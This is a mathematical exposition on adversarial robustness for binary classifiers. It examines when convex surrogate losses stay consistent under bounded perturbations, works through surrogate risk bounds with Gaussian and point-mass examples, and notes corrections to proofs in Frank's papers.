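Attacks on images often limit the change to each pixel, so the relevant norm is the largest change in any coordinate. The adversary can then merge the two Gaussians once ε reaches half the largest difference between the means in any coordinate. Below that radius, an optimal attack moves the two means towards each other in each coordinate, each by ε or until they meet, and the same argument gives uniqueness.

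This threshold can be low even when the classes are easy to tell apart. Suppose the data have 10,000 coordinates, σ = 1, and the class means differ by 0.1 in each. Without an attack, the best classifier mislabels about 3 points in 10 million. At ε = 0.04, the lowest possible robust error is 16%, and the optimal classifier is unique. From ε = 0.05 on, no classifier has a robust error below 50%, and the usual convex losses are inconsistent.

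### Separated classes and isolated points

For data without a density, the upper bound of half the tied mass still limits the failure. Every classifier for the moved data gets half of the tied mass wrong, so this half can't exceed the lowest robust error. It follows that, for every loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense and every data distribution,

lim sup R^ε(f_n) ≤ 2 min R^ε

along any minimising sequence of the adversarial surrogate risk. Frank does not state this inequality.

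If the lowest robust error is zero, the inequality makes the loss adversarially consistent, as Meunier and colleagues had already proved. Frank derives the same result from the minimax theorem. In this case, no permitted attack can force any error, so after every attack the probability of label +1 is 0 or 1 at almost every point, and there are no ties. This case includes all data whose classes lie more than 2ε apart.

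Two data points are enough to attain the factor of 2. Suppose they have opposite labels, have weight 1/2 each, and are at most 2ε apart. The adversary can move both to the midpoint, so the lowest robust error is 1/2, and the lowest surrogate risk for a convex loss is φ(0). Let f_n take only the values 1/n and −1/n, with the correct sign at both data points and the wrong sign at some other point within ε of each. Its surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which tends to the minimum φ(0) as n grows. Its ordinary error is 0, but its robust error is 1, twice the minimum.

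With weights 0.6 and 0.4 instead, merging the points gives η* = 0.4. There are no ties, and every ordinarily consistent loss is adversarially consistent at every radius.

When two equally weighted points are exactly 2ε apart, Frank's definition of equivalence stops working. Frank puts the class −1 point at −ε and the class +1 point at ε, so that 0 is the only place both can reach. Three of the optimal classifiers are:

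| Points labelled +1 | Robust error from class −1 | Robust error from class +1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1/2 | 0 |
| x ≥ 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x > 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first two are equivalent up to degeneracy, because every set between them contains the whole ball around the class +1 point. The last two are also equivalent, since they differ only at 0. But the first and the last are not equivalent, because labelling −ε as +1 in addition to x > 0 gives a set between them with robust error 1. Equivalence up to degeneracy is therefore not transitive on these data.

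Frank shows that the other two tests for uniqueness, comparing errors from class −1 and looking for an optimal attack without ties, still agree when the data has no density. Both correctly rule out uniqueness here, and Frank suggests that they could replace the definition for such data.

Another example, not in the published papers, shows that the original definition can lead to the wrong conclusion about consistency. Let class −1 have mass 1/4 at −ε and another 1/4 spread evenly over [−3ε, −ε], and let class +1 be the mirror image. Every optimal classifier labels the points between −4ε and 0 as −1 and those between 0 and 4ε as +1. The point 0 can have either label, and the robust error is 1/4 in both cases. The adversarial Bayes classifier is therefore unique up to degeneracy.

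Convex losses are still not consistent here. Let f_n equal −n below −ε/n, 1/n on [−ε/n, 0), −1/n at 0, and n above 0. The surrogate risk tends to its minimum, φ(0)/2, because only the two heavy points and a vanishing share of the rest incur a loss near φ(0). But the adversary can cause both heavy points to be misclassified, so the robust error tends to 1/2, twice the optimum. Comparing errors from class −1 gives the right answer, since these are 0 or 1/4 depending on the label of 0.

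### Samples and populations of images

An image data set is a finite sample, so its empirical distribution has no density. If no two training images of opposite classes lie within 2ε of each other, some classifier has zero robust error on the training set. In that case, as a convex surrogate risk on the training set approaches its minimum, the robust training error goes to zero.

Separation between the classes in a sample is weak evidence that they are separated in the population. Suppose we draw 50,000 points from a single Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and label them by coin tosses. Two of these points are typically about 78 apart, and with probability above 99.9% no two are within 70 of each other. In that case the sample is perfectly separated for every ε up to 35. In the population the two classes have the same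 distribution, so the lowest robust error is 1/2 and every convex loss is inconsistent at every positive radius.

Ties are also more common in samples than in populations, because all training points usually have the same weight. An isolated pair of oppositely labeled points within 2ε of each other creates a tie. In a sample of n points, each such pair adds 1/n to both the lowest robust error and the worst failure. A −1 point within 2ε of two +1 points creates no tie, because the +1 points outweigh it.

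Morris and colleagues prove that minimising the robust error on a large enough sample gives a classifier close to the population's Bayes classifier. If the boundary is smooth, the sample size in d dimensions must grow slightly faster than ε^(−2d). For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, that is more than 10^20 points, ignoring constants.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a classifier's robust error with the ordinary Bayes error. Up to constant factors, the gap is the sum of the classifier's ordinary excess error and the probability that the classifier assigns both labels within the ball around a data point. In a tied region, a convex surrogate risk near its minimum doesn't guarantee that this probability is small.

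For real images, the factor of 2 gives a rough limit on how much inconsistency could matter. Frank cites 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. If the attacks used to measure it found nearly all the errors, the lowest possible robust error is at most about 29%. If the true minimum were only 1%, a sequence that minimised a convex surrogate risk on the population would end with a robust error of at most 2%. Most of the 29% error would then have to come from limited data, limited networks or incomplete optimisation. However, the inequality covers only two classes, and CIFAR-10 has ten. Frank leaves consistency with more than two classes as an open problem.

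## How fast robust error falls when the condition holds

Where the uniqueness condition holds, the consistency theorem guarantees that the robust error tends to its minimum but gives no rate. If training stops with the surrogate risk 0.01 above its minimum, an inequality relating the two quantities is needed to bound how far the robust error is from its own minimum. Frank proved three such inequalities in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025). They bound the *excess robust error*, R^ε(f) − min R^ε, in terms of the *excess surrogate risk*, R_φ^ε(f) − min R_φ^ε.

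Bartlett and colleagues had proved the standard bound for learning without an attacker. Let Ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C_φ*((1 + θ)/2). If the loss is convex and consistent, then for every function f,

Ψ(R(f) − min R) ≤ R_φ(f) − min R_φ.

For the hinge loss, Ψ(θ) = θ, so the excess error is at most the excess hinge risk. For the exponential loss, Ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), which is about θ²/2 when θ is small. An excess exponential risk of 0.0002 therefore allows an excess error of 0.02. Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, showed that a square-root rate is the best possible for a class of smooth convex losses that includes the logistic loss.

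### Two linear bounds

If some classifier has zero robust error, the excess robust error is at most 1/φ(0) times the excess surrogate risk, by the earlier inequality R^ε(f) ≤ R_φ^ε(f)/φ(0). The factor is 1 for the hinge and exponential losses and 1.44 for the logistic loss. No smaller factor works, because f could be 0 on a small region among the class +1 points and have large values of the correct sign elsewhere. Each class +1 point within ε of that region is then an error with a loss of exactly φ(0).

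The other linear bound allows the classes to overlap. Suppose that η* stays at least α away from 1/2 at almost every point after an attack that forces the most surrogate loss. This is Massart's condition, applied to the moved data. Let

g(α) = φ(0) − C_φ*(1/2 − α),

which is how far a prediction of 0 is from optimal where the label probability is 1/2 ± α. Frank proves that, whenever g(α) > 0,

excess robust error ≤ ((3 + √5)/2) · (1/g(α)) · excess surrogate risk.

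The constant (3 + √5)/2 is about 2.62. The hinge loss has g(α) = 2α, and the exponential loss has g(α) = 1 − √(1 − 4α²), which is about 2α² when α is small. At α = 0.25, the whole factor is 5.2 for the hinge loss and 19.5 for the exponential loss. At α = 0.01, it is 131 for the hinge loss and about 13,000 for the exponential loss. The logistic loss has nearly the same factors as the exponential loss at both values of α.

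For non-convex losses with C_φ*(1/2) < φ(0), we can take α = 0, which gives a bound for every data distribution. The factor for the ρ-margin loss is 5.2, but Frank and Niles-Weed had already obtained a factor of 1 for that loss, so the constant isn't always the best possible.

### Three cases in the proof

The attack moves each data point x to a point x′, and the proof uses these pairs to split the excess robust error into two kinds of gap. For a point x of class +1, the *attack gap* is 1 if f classifies x′ correctly but misclassifies another point in the ball around x, and 0 otherwise. The *label gap* at x′ is the expected error of f there minus min(η*, 1 − η*). The excess surrogate risk splits in the same way, with losses in place of errors. All of these gaps are nonnegative.

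By the bound for ordinary learning, the label gap in error is at most 1/g(α) times the label gap in loss. To handle the attack gap, Frank fixes a cutoff β > 0 and considers three cases:

- The attack gap is 0. Only the label gap counts, and the ordinary bound is enough.
- The attack gap is 1 and f(x′) ≥ β. The worst loss in the ball is at least φ(0), while the loss at x′ is at most φ(β). The attack gap in loss is therefore at least φ(0) − φ(β).
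- The attack gap is 1 and f(x′) lies between 0 and β. The losses for both labels at x′ are then at least φ(β), so the label gap in loss is at least φ(β) − C_φ*(1/2 − α).

Frank chooses β so that φ(0) − φ(β) = t·g(α), and so φ(β) − C_φ*(1/2 − α) = (1 − t)·g(α). In units of 1/g(α), the required factor is then 1/t for large predictions and 1 + 1/(1 − t) for small ones. The second factor has two terms because the same label gap in loss has to bound both gaps in error. The two factors are equal when t = (3 − √5)/2, where both are (3 + √5)/2.

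### Satisfying the condition by a narrow margin

For the equal-width bell curves with weights 0.51 and 0.49, α is 0.01 once the adversary can make them coincide. The usual convex losses are consistent for these data, but the guarantee is very weak. Frank's bound ensures an excess robust error of at most 0.01 only if the excess hinge risk is below 0.00008 or the excess exponential risk is below 0.0000008.

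A large factor in an upper bound doesn't mean that training converges slowly. But on these data, the constant functions 1/n have the optimal robust error and the functions sin(πx/ε)/n have a robust error of 1. For large n, the exponential risk of both is about 0.0002 above the minimum, so we can hardly tell from an excess of that size which kind of function training has found.

### The smallest possible factor

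Frank leaves open whether her bounds are optimal. For convex losses that are consistent in the ordinary sense, a shorter argument that is not in the published papers gives the best factor for each α.

Suppose f(x′) > 0 and the adversary can make f misclassify every class +1 point that the attack moves to x′. The class −1 points moved there are also misclassified, because f(x′) has the wrong sign for them. All the data at x′ are then errors, so the excess error per unit of mass is 1 − min(η*, 1 − η*) = 1/2 + |η* − 1/2|. The worst loss is at least φ(0) for both classes, so the excess surrogate risk per unit of mass is at least φ(0) − C_φ*(η*).

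If f merely predicts the less likely label at x′, the excess error is only 2|η* − 1/2|, which is no larger, and the excess surrogate risk is again at least φ(0) − C_φ*(η*). Mixtures of these cases obey the same ratio, and so do points where f(x′) ≤ 0, by symmetry. The ratio falls as η* moves away from 1/2, which gives

excess robust error ≤ ((1/2 + α)/g(α)) · excess surrogate risk.

The uniform distribution on a ball of radius ε, with class weights 1/2 + α and 1/2 − α, shows that no smaller factor is valid. The functions equal to −1/n at the centre and 1/n elsewhere have an excess robust error of 1/2 + α, while their excess surrogate risk tends to g(α) as n grows. The factor cannot be reduced even if only small excesses are considered. If the data consist of many such balls, far apart, a function can fail on a few of them and predict optimally on the rest, which makes both excesses small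 but leaves their ratio unchanged.

| α | Hinge, Frank's factor | Hinge, smallest factor | Exponential, Frank's factor | Exponential, smallest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 19.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 3 | 130 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 131 | 25.5 | 13,000 | 2,550 |

At α = 1/2, the smallest factor equals 1/φ(0), which matches the bound for zero robust error. Frank's factor is at most about 5.2 times the smallest factor, so most of its growth as α shrinks is unavoidable.

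### When η* comes arbitrarily close to 1/2

Uniqueness requires only that η* almost never equals 1/2 exactly. In many examples, η* takes every value near 1/2, so no positive α separates it from 1/2. Frank's general bound covers these cases because it depends on how much of the adversarially perturbed data has η* close to 1/2.

Let h(u) = P*(|η* − 1/2| ≤ u), the share of the moved data whose label probability is within u of 1/2, and let H be the smallest concave function that is at least h everywhere. For an excess surrogate risk z, define u by Ψ(u) = z/6. If C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0) and the attack has no ties, then

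excess robust error ≤ 6u + 6√(2e H(u) log(1/(2H(u)))).

Frank proves that H is continuous with H(0) = 0, so the right-hand side tends to zero as z does. The June 2025 preprint states the formula for all values of H, but the proof supports it only when H(u) ≤ 1/(2e), or about 0.18. Above that value, the root decreases as H grows, and once H exceeds 1/2 the quantity under the root is negative. The proof replaces the root with 1 when H(u) > 1/(2e), which makes the bound trivial.

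The derivation uses the same three cases as before, but the cutoff β now depends on η*, with φ(β) halfway between φ(0) and C_φ*(η*). The penalty for an attack gap is then at least half of φ(0) − C_φ*(η*), which shrinks to zero as η* approaches 1/2. Frank uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to combine points with different penalties, which introduces the square root. She attributes the constant 6 to her proof method, which averages over three cases and two classes.

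The argument for the smallest factor also gives a sharper version of this bound, again new here. Per unit of mass, a moved point adds at most 1/2 + |η* − 1/2| to the excess robust error and at least φ(0) − C_φ*(η*) to the surrogate risk. For a given excess surrogate risk, the worst case is therefore a function that fails on all points with η* within a certain distance of 1/2, where the distance is set so that the total increase in surrogate risk equals the given excess.

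### Bell curves near their threshold

Frank applies the general bound to two equally weighted Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means μ0 < μ1. Below the threshold radius, the optimal attack leaves the means D = μ1 − μ0 − 2ε apart. (The preprint's main text introduces this attack under the condition μ1 − μ0 < 2ε. The inequality should be the other way round, as it is in the appendix.) On the moved data, η* is within u of 1/2 exactly when x is within

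Δ(u) = (σ²/D) log((1/2 + u)/(1/2 − u))

of the midpoint. For small u this distance is about 4σ²u/D. The moved data have density e^(−D²/(8σ²))/(σ√(2π)) at the midpoint, so multiplying by the width 2Δ(u) gives

h(u) ≈ (8/√(2π)) · (σ/D) · e^(−D²/(8σ²)) · u.

The slope is at most about 3.2σ/D. Frank's paper gives 16σ²/D, which can't be right in general because it changes with the unit of measurement, while label probabilities don't. For σ = 1, the paper's bound is valid but loose, about five times too large when D is small. For σ = 0.1 and D = 0.1, the formula gives 1.6, which would make h(1/2) at most 0.8, but h(1/2) is the share of all the moved data, which is 1.

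The paper also relies on h being concave, so that h lies below its tangent at the origin. It derives concavity from the assumption μ1 − μ0 ≤ √2σ, but the proof contains a sign error. A corrected calculation shows that h is concave exactly when D ≤ 2σ/√3, or about 1.15σ. This condition holds whenever ε is close enough to the threshold.

As ε approaches half the distance between the means, D tends to zero and the slope grows without limit. The guarantee therefore weakens steadily, and at the threshold it no longer holds.

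For these data the sharper version of the bound is exact. The worst functions make the best prediction outside an interval around the midpoint and alternate finely between tiny positive and negative values inside it. For means −1 and 1 and σ = 1, the table shows how small the excess surrogate risk must be to guarantee an excess robust error of at most 0.1. The columns for Frank's bound use the corrected slope.

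| ε | Slope of h at 0 | Hinge, Frank's bound | Hinge, exact | Exponential, Frank's bound | Exponential, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.013 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.9 | 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0025 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.99 | 160 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00025 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Frank's general bound is far too pessimistic here, particularly for the exponential loss, but the exact requirement also becomes severe near the threshold. If s is the slope and z is a small excess surrogate risk, the worst excess robust error is about ½√(sz) for the hinge loss and 0.57 s^(2/3) z^(1/3) for the exponential loss. Frank's bound gives √z, up to a logarithmic factor, for the hinge loss and z^(1/4) for the exponential loss.

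Without an attacker, an excess hinge risk of up to 0.1 would be enough for the same guarantee. In that case, a wrong prediction close to the boundary adds almost nothing to the error, because the two labels are almost equally likely there. Under attack, a wrong sign close to the boundary can cause errors on both classes, which adds at least 1/2 per unit of probability mass, even if the two labels are equally likely.

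### Comparison with earlier bounds

Frank says that, to her knowledge, her bounds are the first for the surrogate risks most common in adversarial training. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) had proved a bound for a modified ρ-margin loss in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*. Li and Telgarsky had covered convex losses, but only for the best threshold rather than a threshold of zero.

The choice of threshold greatly affects robust error on the bell curves. At ε = 0.99, the worst function with excess exponential risk 2 × 10⁻⁷ has an excess robust error of 0.1 when thresholded at zero. Thresholding the same function just above its tiny positive values gives a half-line with an excess robust error of about 0.0001.

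Frank also leaves open how the bounds combine with the number of samples that learning requires. In ordinary learning, convex losses whose risk is easy to minimise from few samples tend to have weaker surrogate risk bounds, as Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014) describe in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*.

### Which data keep the labels uneven

Which original distributions keep η* away from 1/2 after the attack, as the linear bound requires, is an open problem. The distribution with a jump from 1/4 to 3/4 has already shown that Massart's condition on the original data isn't enough. (Frank's preprint cites this distribution as Example 4.6 of *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*. In the current version of that paper it is Example 4.5, and Frank uses the number 4.6 for the example with the degenerate interval.)

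Frank's hinge factor differs greatly between the two variants of that distribution that restore uniqueness at ε = 0.1. With a gap of at least 0.2 between the halves, α stays at 1/4 and the factor is 5.2. With a jump from 1/4 to 0.8 and no gap, η* is about 0.516 in the band and the factor is 81.

On the line, the endpoint equation gives a partial answer, which is also new. Suppose a regular optimal classifier changes from −1 to +1 at a, and the densities are continuous and positive at a − ε and a + ε. By complementary slackness, every optimal attack moves the class −1 points just above a − ε to just above a. It can move class +1 points there only from just above a + ε. Since p1(a + ε) = p0(a − ε), the proportion by which class +1 can outweigh class −1 in an interval just above a goes to zero as the interval shrinks. But +1 must be the better label there, so η* is at least 1/2 and comes arbitrarily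 close to 1/2 on a set of positive mass.

So no α > 0 works for such data. For a convex loss on the line, the linear bound can apply only if the optimal classifier gives every point the same label, or changes its label at a point a where a density jumps or vanishes at a − ε or a + ε. For two Gaussians with means −1 and 1, σ = 1 and weights 0.51 and 0.49, only the general bound applies when ε < 1, while the linear bound applies with α = 0.01 when ε ≥ 1.
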